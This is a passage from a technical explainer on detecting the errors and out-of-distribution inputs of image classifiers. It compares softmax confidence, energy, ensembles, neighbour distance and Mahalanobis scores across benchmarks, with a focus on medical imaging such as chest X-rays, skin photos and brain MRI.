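It is 0 when one label has all the probability and highest when the labels share it equally. With two labels, entropy and confidence always rank scans in the same order. With three they can differ. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have an entropy of 1 bit, while 50%, 25% and 25% have 1.5 bits, though the confidence is 50% in both cases. (Semantic entropy, a variant for language models, groups answers by meaning first.)

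Neither measure reflects the overall level of the raw scores, because adding the same number to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raw scores of 6 and 2 give a confidence of 98%, and so do 3 and −1. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the level:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

The energy is roughly minus the highest raw score, so the two scans have energies of −6.0 and −3.0. A high energy triggers the alarm. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 photo and a house number had confidences of 1.00 and 0.99 but energies of −11.2 and −7.1. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, using energy instead of confidence cut the share of foreign images accepted from 51% to 33%, averaged over six datasets. The average AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92, and AUROC fell for textures and house numbers.

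The training loss depends only on the differences between raw scores and doesn't fix their level, so it need not lower the energy of training images, although Liu and colleagues argue that training does this. Energy may work mainly because ordinary images tend to have longer embeddings, as Sun and colleagues found, and longer embeddings produce larger raw scores. The difference in length is a side effect of training, and a developer can't count on it in every network.

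The next two estimates use several versions of the model. Many networks train with dropout, which switches off random units at each step, and then use every unit once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on, a method known as Monte Carlo dropout:

1. Run the scan through the network many times, with different random units switched off each time.
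2. Average the outputs to get the prediction.
3. Measure how much the outputs vary, and flag the scan if they vary too much.

In one test, networks extrapolated measurements of carbon dioxide in the air well beyond the training period. The predictions were implausible with or without the repeated runs, but the repeated runs at least showed the network's uncertainty.

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks separately (five by default) and average their probabilities. The networks differ only in their random seeds. Jain and Bates found that random seeds cause more uncertainty than the choice of training data. Also giving each network its own bootstrap sample made the results worse, probably because each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training items.

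### Ambiguity and lack of data

A classifier can be uncertain about a scan because the scan is ambiguous or because the training data contained too few similar scans. Researchers call the first kind aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty, and more training data can reduce only the epistemic kind.

An ensemble can separate the two, at least in principle. The entropy of the averaged probabilities is the total uncertainty. The average of the networks' own entropies estimates the ambiguity, and whatever is left over is disagreement between networks, which estimates the lack of data. Here are three invented scans, with entropies in bits:

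| Scan | Probability of effusion, five networks | Total | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 95%, 90%, 50%, 10%, 5% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Collapsed lung | 98%, 98%, 98%, 98%, 98% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

The first two scans have the same averaged confidence, 50%, so only the split distinguishes them. No measure in the table flags the collapsed lung, because all five networks make the same mistake.

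In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) define epistemic uncertainty by its effect on errors. Suppose that 60% of specialists would call a kind of scan an effusion and 40% would call it an opacity. The best possible classifier answers "effusion" and still disagrees with 40% of them, while a classifier that answers "opacity" disagrees with 60%. Ambiguity accounts for 40 points of the second classifier's error rate, and the other 20 are its regret, which a better model could avoid.

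### A model whose uncertainty is a distance

In a Gaussian process, uncertainty from lack of data and distance to known cases can be the same thing. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that treats the outputs at different inputs as correlated, with a similarity function $k$ that sets how strongly. Suppose that the variance is 1 before any training, and that there is one training point with a noise-free label $y_1$. At a distance $d$ from that point,

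$$k = e^{-d^2/2}, \qquad \text{prediction} = k \, y_1, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 - k^2$$

| Distance | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Predictive variance | 0 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.9999 |

Variance increases with distance, so the two rank inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC on any test. By a distance of 3, the training point has almost no effect, and the variance is nearly as high as it was before training.

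With more training points, the two measures agree slightly less. If a second training point lies at distance 1 on the opposite side of the new input, the variance falls from 0.63 to 0.35, though the nearest neighbour is no closer. The variance depends on how the training points surround the input but not on their labels, so neighbours with conflicting labels don't raise it. A Gaussian process for noisy data represents that kind of uncertainty with a separate term.

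An ordinary classifier can become more confident as an input moves away from its training data. Suppose a classifier has one input feature, $x$, its training scans all lie between −1 and 1, and its raw score for effusion exceeds its raw score for opacity by $2x$. Its confidence is 88% at $x = 1$ and over 99.999999% at $x = 10$, where it has no data. Confidence depends on how far the input is from the boundary between the labels, and an input can be far from both that boundary and the training data.

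An ensemble doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose three networks learn raw-score differences of $x$, $2x$ and $3x$. At $x = 1$, their probabilities for effusion are 73%, 88% and 95%. At $x = 10$, where they have no data, the differences range from 10 to 30, but all three probabilities exceed 99.99%. The probabilities agree more closely there because softmax converts all large differences to values near 100%. Dropout doesn't necessarily have the behaviour in the table either. Gal and Ghahramani prove that it approximates a kind of Gaussian process, but that process's similarity function comes from the network's own units and needn't fade with distance.

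*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) argues that distance to the boundary and distance to the training data matter equally. It develops SNGP, a network whose last layer is an approximate Gaussian process and whose hidden layers can stretch distances only by a limited amount. SNGP is a version of distance-preserving training, so it presumably has the same weakness of depending on the choice of distance between inputs.

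### Four patterns of neighbours

An input's nearest known cases can be close to it or far away, and their labels can agree or disagree. The table lists the signals that should trigger an alarm for each combination. It groups credibility, from Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, with softmax confidence because both respond to competing labels.

| Nearest known cases | Example | Softmax confidence, credibility | Distance | Ensemble disagreement |
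|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near and agree | Clear, ordinary effusion | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Near and disagree | Faint effusion that could be an opacity | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Far and agree | Collapsed lung whose closest matches are all effusions | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Far and disagree | Scan of the wrong body part | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

The case in the third row is the strongest reason to add distance to a classifier that already reports its confidence. Ensemble disagreement should also help in that case, but only if the networks extrapolate in different directions. Distance shouldn't be used alone, and the second row gives the strongest reason why.

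Some failures also fall in the first row, where no signal gives a warning. Examples include the dogs in Li and colleagues' study, whose embeddings overlapped with those of cats, and ordinary scans that the classifier misreads even though the neighbours all support its answer.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Which signal is most useful depends on how often each pattern occurs, and experiments are needed to measure that. The most influential comparison is probably FD-Shifts, a benchmark that Jaeger and colleagues built in 2022. They noticed that researchers in four fields were all trying to detect a classifier's failures but tested their methods separately and with different measures. Researchers tested OOD detection methods almost entirely on new classes, and most of the other methods only on ordinary test data.

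They argue for scoring failures instead of origin partly because origin is ill-defined. Nobody can say exactly how blurred a photo must be to count as an outlier, but whether the classifier got it wrong is clear. They also object to AUROC as the main measure of failure detection because some methods change the classifier, and with it the set of errors to detect. A method that makes the classifier worse might add many easily spotted errors and so earn a higher AUROC.

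In one of their comparisons, ConfidNet, which trains an extra module to estimate the probability of the true label, had a higher AUROC on CIFAR-100 than confidence averaged over dropout runs. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds, was lower with dropout (6.7%) than with ConfidNet (7.3%).

FD-Shifts uses this average error rate throughout. It covers six datasets, including wildlife photos, tissue images and house numbers, and four kinds of test:

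- ordinary test images
- unseen subclasses of known classes, like the unfamiliar breed of ape
- 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths
- new classes, some similar to the known ones and some not

FD-Shifts included softmax confidence, entropy, several scores from 50 dropout runs, the highest raw score, and three methods that train the network to estimate its own reliability. Its only distance-based score was the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. It included no nearest-neighbour scores or deep ensembles, so it doesn't directly compare confidence scores with example-based ones.

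Softmax confidence did best overall. Either the plain version or the one averaged over dropout runs was best or close to best on every ordinary test set and every shift except new classes. The table compares plain confidence with Mahalanobis distance for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, showing the average error rate among accepted predictions in percent (lower is better).

| Test | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
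|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Unseen subclasses | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| Corrupted images | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| New classes: CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes: TinyImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| New classes: house numbers | 45.6 | 47.0 |

(For new classes, the researchers left out ordinary images that the classifier misread, to keep the focus on the foreign ones.)

This pattern is consistent with the table of neighbours. Errors on ordinary images presumably occur mostly near the boundary between two labels, where confidence is low but the distance to the neighbours is normal. Distance outperforms confidence only when none of the available labels is correct, and even then not in every case.

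Jaeger and colleagues also found that many comparisons unintentionally understate how well softmax confidence detects errors. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, a confidence very close to 1 can round to exactly 1, which erases the ranking among such cases. In the usual 32-bit format, this happened to 82% of a vision transformer's confidences on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95. When a new score beats softmax confidence on a very confident network, part of its lead may therefore come from rounding.

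Separating ambiguity from lack of data as sources of uncertainty didn't prove useful. Disagreement between dropout runs had no advantage in catching new classes, though it should have been best at that.

### What later benchmarks changed

More recent work mostly confirms that softmax confidence is hard to beat on ordinary inputs. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, tested networks that recognize actions from video and motion data. On three of four datasets, plain confidence let through fewer errors than energy or the highest raw score. On the largest, Kinetics-600, the average error rate was 4.6% with confidence and 6.6% with energy. On the fourth, a set of kitchen videos, the scores were nearly tied. *VOLTA* (2026) cites earlier research reporting that many scores that beat softmax confidence at OOD detection are worse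 at separating right from wrong predictions on ordinary inputs.

The revision comes from a test by Li and colleagues, who trained the CutMix network. The test mixes ordinary and foreign images and counts every accepted foreign image as an error. It also includes the $k$-th-neighbour distance, which FD-Shifts did not include. The table gives average error rates among accepted predictions, in percent.

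| Test | Softmax confidence | Neighbour distance | Both, with two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 with near-OOD | 20.3 | 22.1 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-100 with far-OOD | 36.8 | 34.7 | 33.5 |
| ImageNet with near-OOD | 24.1 | 26.1 | 22.9 |
| ImageNet with far-OOD | 9.8 | 10.3 | 7.9 |

(The rows aren't comparable with each other, because the error rate depends on how many foreign images each test contains.)

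Neighbour distance alone beats softmax confidence in only one of the four rows. Combining the two beats using either alone in all four, so the examples contain information that softmax confidence lacks. The gain is largest for far-OOD images and smallest for near-OOD ones, where a hospital needs it more.

The combined figures somewhat overstate the benefit of a second score. For each share of ordinary images accepted, the measure uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, so adding a score can never make the result worse. A hospital would have to fix its thresholds in advance. Li and colleagues tested thresholds fixed this way with a different second score, ReAct, which clips unusually large values inside the network. They set the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the foreign data and then tested on handwritten digits. They measured performance with F1, which balances accepting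 correct predictions against letting errors through and has a maximum of 100. Confidence alone scored 24.4, ReAct alone 24.9 and the pair 26.0. The pair would have scored 31.9 with thresholds chosen on the digits themselves, so most of the possible improvement depended on knowing what the foreign images would look like.

Paplhám and colleagues explain why it is hard for a single score to detect both OOD inputs and failures. The best possible score for OOD detection is the ratio of how common an input is among OOD data to how common it is among ordinary data, which doesn't depend on the labels. The best possible score for failure detection is the expected error rate at that input, which is the sum of ambiguity and regret. The two scores agree only in special cases, because a rare input can be easy and a common one can be hard.

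The researchers compared fourteen uncertainty methods on datasets where several people had labelled each image, so that they could estimate regret. On CIFAR-10 photos with about 50 labels each, they ranked the methods by how well they picked out high regret and by how well they detected out-of-distribution (OOD) images. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18 for near-OOD images and 0.04 for far-OOD ones, while the regret ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking for failure detection. A method's place in an OOD benchmark was therefore a poor guide to how well it would catch errors on those photos. The correlations between the regret and OOD rankings were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47, for a network that guesses ages from faces.

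They also revisit the disappointing attempts to separate ambiguity from lack of data. Earlier researchers had taken a high correlation between the two estimates as a sign that methods can't distinguish these sources of uncertainty. But on the CIFAR-10 photos, the true values have a correlation of 0.87, because the classifier does worst on images that people also find ambiguous. Such data can't show whether separate estimates help. On two datasets where the true values clearly differ, combining a method's two estimates brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than its better estimate alone. Jaeger and colleagues' practical conclusion stands for now, though the test data partly explain the earlier poor results.

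### Multiplying confidence by similarity

Two thresholds are one way to combine confidence with distance. Park, Jung and Teoh, in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, merge them into a single score:

$$S(x) = s(x) \cdot \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)} \cos(z_{(i)}, z)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in the new input, by default the negative energy, and $z$ is the input's embedding. The sum runs over the $k$ training items with the highest product of confidence $s_{(i)}$ and similarity to the input, where similarity is the cosine between the embeddings $z$ and $z_{(i)}$ and is at most 1. A training image classified with high confidence can therefore be chosen over a closer one classified with less confidence. The method flags the input if its score is low.

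Here are three invented scans, with confidence in units of negative energy:

| Scan | Confidence | Neighbours' confidence | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 6 | 6 | 0.9 | 32.4 |
| Borderline | 2 | 3 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Remote | 6 | 6 | 0.2 | 7.2 |

A single threshold of 10 accepts the clear scan and flags both the remote scan, which confidence alone would miss, and the borderline scan, which similarity alone would miss.

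The researchers tested this on ImageNet with ten neighbours and a random 1% of the training images. The table shows the percentage of foreign images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ordinary ones. The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 columns each show averages over five foreign datasets.

| Score | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, RegNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 40.0 | 24.7 | 66.3 |
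| $k$-th-neighbour distance | 42.7 | 31.3 | 70.1 |
| Nearest Neighbor Guidance | 27.8 | 16.5 | 64.6 |

The gains on ImageNet are large, considering that both components already existed. Multiplying energy by the ordinary neighbour score gave 33.5% on ResNet-50, so a good part of the gains comes from the details of the formula. Weighting the neighbours by confidence matters most. Without that weighting the figure was 36.2%, whereas the weighted neighbour term without the new image's confidence gave 30.3%.

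On CIFAR-100 the gain almost disappears. Park and colleagues attribute this to a weak classifier trained on small, low-quality images, and they found that the method generally does well only where the underlying confidence does. They also tested it with new photos of the ImageNet classes as the in-distribution data, a mild covariate shift that a detector should tolerate. With RegNet, the method still accepted only 22.0% of OOD images, compared with 32.9% for energy. All these tests measure OOD detection, not whether the combined score catches more wrong predictions than softmax confidence. The later benchmarks give reason to check that separately.

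The way the method chooses neighbours makes it less suitable for selecting cases to show a radiologist. A training scan with a similarity of 0.6 and a confidence of 6 ranks above one with a similarity of 0.95 and a confidence of 3. The radiologist would therefore see clear-cut cases and miss the doubtful ones nearby, which might be the best evidence that the new scan is doubtful too. A hospital could avoid this by using separate methods to compute the score and choose the displayed cases.

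### Cost and what an alarm means

| Signal | Extra work per scan | Extra storage | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, entropy | Almost none | None | The labels compete |
| Energy | Almost none | None | All the raw scores are low |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Many runs, such as 50 | None | Small changes to the network change the answer |
| Deep ensemble | Four more networks to run | Four more networks | Networks with the same training disagree |
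| Neighbour distance | One search | Embeddings of the reference set | No known case is close |
| Nearest Neighbor Guidance | One search | Embeddings and confidences of the reference set | Confidence or similarity is low |

Ensembles also multiply the computation needed for training. SNGP takes less computation than ensembles or dropout because it needs only one run. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) found that SNGP adds only a little to the running time of an ordinary network.

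Neighbour methods are the only ones in the table that need training data at run time. The alarm needs only the embeddings of a 1% sample of ImageNet, about 13,000 images. Showing the neighbours to a user requires the images themselves. In a hospital, that means either keeping identifiable patients' scans available wherever the classifier runs or removing the identifying information.

Example-based signals give the person who receives the alarm something to check. A radiologist can't tell from a confidence of 55% whether the scan is ambiguous or unlike anything in the training data. If the nearest training cases are close to the scan but split between effusion and opacity, another kind of examination might settle the diagnosis. If they are all far away, the classifier's answer has little support in the training data, and the radiologist should read the scan without it. An ensemble can suggest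 the same distinction with two numbers, but it doesn't provide cases for the radiologist to check.

A lack-of-data alarm may be a poor way for the hospital to choose which scans to label for retraining. Paplhám and colleagues tested an ideal version of this method, using the true regret to choose which images to label. On seven sets of real-world images, it generally did no better than choosing at random, and choosing by the entropy of the network's prediction usually worked better. A scan on which the model does badly may be too rare for its label to improve many other predictions.

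## Automatic warnings in medical imaging

Most tests so far used everyday photos, where a foreign image often shows something completely different from the training data. Medical images of the same type look rather alike, and the signs of a disease may fill only a small part of the scan. A score that works on photos may therefore fail on scans.

In an early comparison, *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021) found that a method that detected unfamiliar images well in a standard benchmark did poorly on chest X-rays. When they gave images of house numbers to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average detected them with an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.94 for softmax confidence. They then trained a network to tell enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and tested it on X-rays with fractures. The AUROC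 fell to 0.58 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.68 for softmax confidence. In a plot of the embeddings, the fractures overlapped heavily with the two known classes.

Another of their networks had the same labels as the hospital's classifier, lung opacity and pleural effusion. When it received X-rays with fractures or pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.53 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.46 for softmax confidence. Pneumonia usually shows up as an opacity, so it is an especially close case of near-OOD. ODIN, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017, was the exception in both tests, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.86. It alters each image slightly to raise the network's confidence, which tends to work better on familiar images.

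### Recognizing foreign images

*OpenMIBOOD* is a much larger test of the same kind. Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 scores, none of which requires retraining the classifier, on three benchmarks built from 14 datasets.

| Benchmark | What the classifier identifies | Covariate shift | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Dividing cells, lookalikes or neither | Other slide scanners | Other cancers, in people and dogs | Cervical and breast cells with other stains |
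| Endoscopy | Surgical instruments in gallbladder operations | Smoke | Other instruments and operations | Bowel polyps, cataract surgery |
| Brain MRI | Alzheimer's disease or normal cognition | Another scanner, another type of MRI | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | Hearts and abdomens |

The next table gives AUROCs for six of the scores. ViM adds the energy score to a measure of how far an embedding deviates in directions where the training embeddings hardly vary.

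| Score | Tissue: covariate | Tissue: near | Tissue: far | Endoscopy: covariate | Endoscopy: near | Endoscopy: far | MRI: covariate | MRI: near | MRI: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Nearest Neighbor Guidance | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| $k$-th-neighbour distance | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
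| Mahalanobis, one late layer | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| ViM | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

(These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers tuned the scores on separate images from the same near-OOD datasets.)

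Brain MRI is the best case for neighbour distance in the literature covered so far. Neighbour distance separates foreign scans from ordinary ones almost perfectly, while softmax confidence is close to useless. On tissue slides, neighbour distance does only slightly better than softmax confidence. On endoscopy, both do worse than chance at two of the three tasks, so they tended to rate foreign frames as more familiar than ordinary ones.

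The grasper, a common surgical instrument, shows how that can happen. When the classifier labelled a frame "grasper", its average confidence was 79% for ordinary frames and 94% for frames from robotic kidney operations on pigs. The embeddings of the pig frames were mostly close to those of graspers, apparently because the network had learned to use this label for instruments that don't clearly fit any other. A neighbour search on such a frame would return nearby graspers.

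The result for smoke is harder to explain. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that smoke often drifts through parts of the frame without an instrument, which the network has little need to represent. That would account for an AUROC of about 0.5, but not for 0.34. Perhaps, because surgeons produce the smoke by burning tissue, smoky frames tend to show the instruments that do the burning. If the network recognizes those instruments easily, the frames would look familiar for a reason unrelated to smoke.

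The strong result in the last row of the table comes with a large caveat. The score is a weighted sum of Mahalanobis distances from many layers, and the weights are learned from a set of images that includes foreign ones. It also seems to detect mainly changes of equipment. It was nearly perfect on tissue from another species, imaged with a different scanner at a different institution, but far worse on a different human cell type from the same scanner and institution as the training data. The hospital would therefore get much more reliable warnings about new machines than about new diseases. *OpenMIBOOD* marks the result as potentially misleading, and *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) repeats the warning.

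Scores based on embeddings generally did better on medical images, while scores based on the classifier's outputs did better on ImageNet, so rankings from everyday photos were a poor guide to these results. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest this is because medical images vary less (the standard deviation of pixel brightness was about 0.15 for the tissue and endoscopy images, compared with 0.23 for ImageNet) and medical classifiers usually have few classes. Both could make the training embeddings more compact, so that unusual images stand out. Having few classes also directly makes softmax confidence worse at detecting unusual images. With two labels, it depends only on the difference between the two raw scores, so an image looks odd only when the scores are close.

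Nearest Neighbor Guidance had the largest drop in performance between ImageNet and medical images. On ImageNet, multiplying confidence by similarity worked better than using either alone. On near-OOD brain scans, the product scored 0.57, while neighbour distance alone scored 0.98, because confidence that is no lower on out-of-distribution images can mask the difference in similarity. ODIN had worked well on chest X-rays, but it averaged only 0.54 on near-OOD images across the three benchmarks.

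### Small unfamiliar details

A pacemaker changes only a few pixels of an image, unlike a different scanner, which changes every pixel. For *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) searched half of the frontal X-rays in a large public collection by hand for pacemakers and other devices. They trained a network on scans without devices to recognize pleural effusion, then tested whether each score could pick out scans with a pacemaker. In a parallel test, they trained a network only on scans of men and tested whether each score could pick out scans of women. The table gives AUROCs for one of their two network designs.

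| Score | Pacemakers | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Mahalanobis, sum over all layers | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Mahalanobis, sum without the last hidden layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Most studies measure distance in the last hidden layer, which was the worst choice here. Presumably that layer keeps little information about pacemakers because they don't help the model recognize fluid around the lung. The study didn't include neighbour distance, but a neighbour search in the same layer would use the same embeddings, with the same information missing.

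Users cannot just switch to the best layer, because the researchers found it by checking every layer against the pacemaker scans, and the best layer was different for women. The problem was clearer with artificial marks. Grey squares and white rings were easiest to detect at different depths, and tuning the layer weights for one made the other harder to detect.

Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore suggest dividing the network into four sections, each with its own detector, and flagging a scan if any detector goes off. With thresholds tuned on both tasks, this classified 71% of scans correctly, counting foreign and ordinary scans equally, compared with 68% for the best weighted sum. The 71% is an upper bound, because the tuning used the foreign scans. Adding detectors also increases false alarms. If each of four independent detectors flags 5% of ordinary scans, together they flag $1 - 0.95^4$,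 or about 19%.

Whether a small detail stands out also depends on what the classifier has learned to look for. The red and black ink marks on skin photos, described earlier, are one example. Anthony and colleagues tested this explanation on chest X-rays. They trained networks to recognize enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and added small squares covering 1% of the image. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, by about 6 points of AUROC. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, dark squares were easier to detect, by about 4 points.

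This weakness is worst in the scores that did best on *OpenMIBOOD*. On real marks in skin photos, scores based on hidden layers lost an average of 7.1 points when the marks didn't resemble a lesion, while confidence-based scores lost 1.5. Neighbour distance scored 0.86 on red ink but 0.70 on green, purple and black ink. The marks that were harder to detect also affected the classifier's accuracy, which fell by 20 points with purple ink and 9 with black.

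Colour differences seem to lie mainly along directions in which the training embeddings already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance gives those directions less weight, so a large colour change barely increases it. Removing the directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap, but a developer must already suspect colour to look for them. Slightly varying the colours of the training images raised the neighbour-distance score to 0.77 on the harder inks and barely reduced accuracy, but it made some other scores worse.

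### Wrong predictions

Pacemakers and ink matter to a hospital mainly because they might cause a misdiagnosis. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) trained classifiers on skin photos without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then tested them on images with and without these features. For each score, the table shows one AUROC for recognizing images with rulers or annotations and another for recognizing wrong predictions on the same set of images.

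| Score | Skin: foreign | Skin: wrong | Ultrasound: foreign | Ultrasound: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Mahalanobis, one early layer | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Mahalanobis, several early layers | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.54 |

On ultrasound, the distance detects annotated images fairly well but is almost useless for detecting errors. Softmax confidence is better at detecting errors than annotated images, but it isn't very good at either.

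Part of the reason is that a foreign detail can make a classifier more confident. The researchers painted over the ruler or annotation in 478 images with pixels from elsewhere in the same image, then ran the classifier again. Some predictions were right only when the ruler or annotation was present, presumably because it resembled a pattern that accompanied the diagnosis in the training data. Rejecting low-confidence predictions increased the share of these predictions among the remaining images with a ruler or annotation. A score that keeps them gets a higher AUROC for failure detection, even though they could be wrong once rulers no longer coincide with the right diagnosis.

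For a while, the evidence on errors came mostly from confidence scores. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine scores on six sets of ordinary medical images, including pneumonia X-rays, retina photos and slides of colon tissue. None consistently beat softmax confidence, and the result was the same when most of the comparison was repeated with two other network designs. Ensembles made the classifiers more accurate but did not reliably improve the ranking of their errors.

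The nine included the Trust Score, which compares an input's distances to the predicted class and to the nearest other class. It did about as well as the others on four of the datasets but clearly worse on kidney cells and pneumonia X-rays. In plots of the embeddings, the classes were less well separated in those two datasets than in the rest, so the Trust Score was least reliable where a check on the model's prediction would have been most useful.

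*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) extended the comparison to images that differ from the training data. A silent failure is a wrong prediction that the score fails to flag. None of the scores tested used training examples, but the results show how much room there is for a better signal. The table gives the average error rate, in percent, among predictions accepted using softmax confidence.

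| Task | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | New clinics or batches | New variants of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | – |
| Lung nodules | 6.7 | 8.2 | – | 12.1 |

The 49.3% is for types of skin lesion withheld from training. The classifier only has to choose between benign and malignant, so this is about as good as a coin flip, and the best of the other scores only lowered it to 45.5%. No score was reliable throughout, and one that ranked first on skin photos from one clinic fell behind on photos from another.

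Neighbours probably wouldn't have rescued the worst of these cases. Among the photos from a New York cancer centre, some malignant lesions lay deep inside the benign cluster. They were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data, and the classifier confidently called them benign. Their nearest known cases would be benign lesions, close by and in full agreement, so distance, the Trust Score and credibility would all have accepted the prediction. (The clusters come from a three-dimensional projection of the embeddings, so the true distances could differ somewhat.)

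### Why perfect detection of foreign scans isn't enough

Suppose the hospital reads 100 scans, 20 of them from the new machine. The classifier misreads 8 of the 80 ordinary scans and 3 of the 20 new ones. A detector that gives all 20 new scans a high score and all the others a low one has an AUROC of 1 for foreign scans. But the high scores go to only 3 of the 11 misread scans, and also to 17 of the 89 that the classifier read correctly. Counting ties as half, the AUROC for failure detection is

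$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{11} - \frac{17}{89}\right) \approx 0.54$$

If the classifier had instead misread 15 of the 20 new scans, the same detector would have scored 0.79. How well a detector of unfamiliar images also detects errors therefore depends on how much the change in images reduces the classifier's accuracy, which the distance to known cases doesn't measure.

The choice of layer makes the conflict worse. The early layers that register a new machine or a ruler also encode much that is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Late layers are closer to the decision, but distances there may add little information beyond softmax confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) found that most scores based on an image classifier's embeddings measure how cleanly the classes separate around an image, which confidence already reflects.

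### Neighbours from foundation models

All these medical distances came from the classifier's own embeddings. A separate general-purpose encoder looked like a better source of neighbours in the ImageNet tests, where DINOv2 did best. *CANDOR* (Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn, 2026) reports less encouraging results for medicine. It covers 22 foundation encoders, which are large networks that a developer trains once and then reuses unchanged, adding a small classifier for each finding.

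They wanted to know whether the labels of an image's nearest neighbours could warn of an error. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of the five nearest training images that show the finding, their score is

$$r = 1 - |2\hat{p} - 1|$$

It is 0 when all the neighbours agree and rises as they become more evenly split, so a three-to-two split among five neighbours gives 0.8. They trained classifiers on X-rays from one collection and measured how well each score identified the classifiers' errors. The table gives average AUROCs over 573 combinations of encoder, finding and test site.

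| Score | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.868 |
| Deep ensemble disagreement | 0.759 |
| $k$-nearest-neighbour distance | 0.677 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.659 |
| Disagreement among neighbours' labels | 0.522 |

Neighbour distance gives some information about errors here, but confidence predicts them much better. Disagreement among the neighbours is hardly better than chance. It gives no warning for a patient who has the finding but whose five nearest neighbours don't, because the neighbours then agree on the wrong answer and the score is 0. Disagreement was also less predictive than confidence on every other kind of image, and the gap ranged from wide for tumour tissue (0.66 against 0.92) to narrow for diabetic eye disease (0.64 against 0.66).

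Some of confidence's lead on X-rays may come from the classifiers' thresholds, which the researchers chose to catch 80% of the positive cases in validation data. For a rare finding, the threshold could be a probability of only 10%. A scan with a 15% probability of the finding would then be labeled positive with 15% confidence, while every negative prediction would have at least 90% confidence. Low confidence would therefore mostly mark positive predictions, and for a rare finding most of those are wrong. A higher threshold might reduce confidence's lead.

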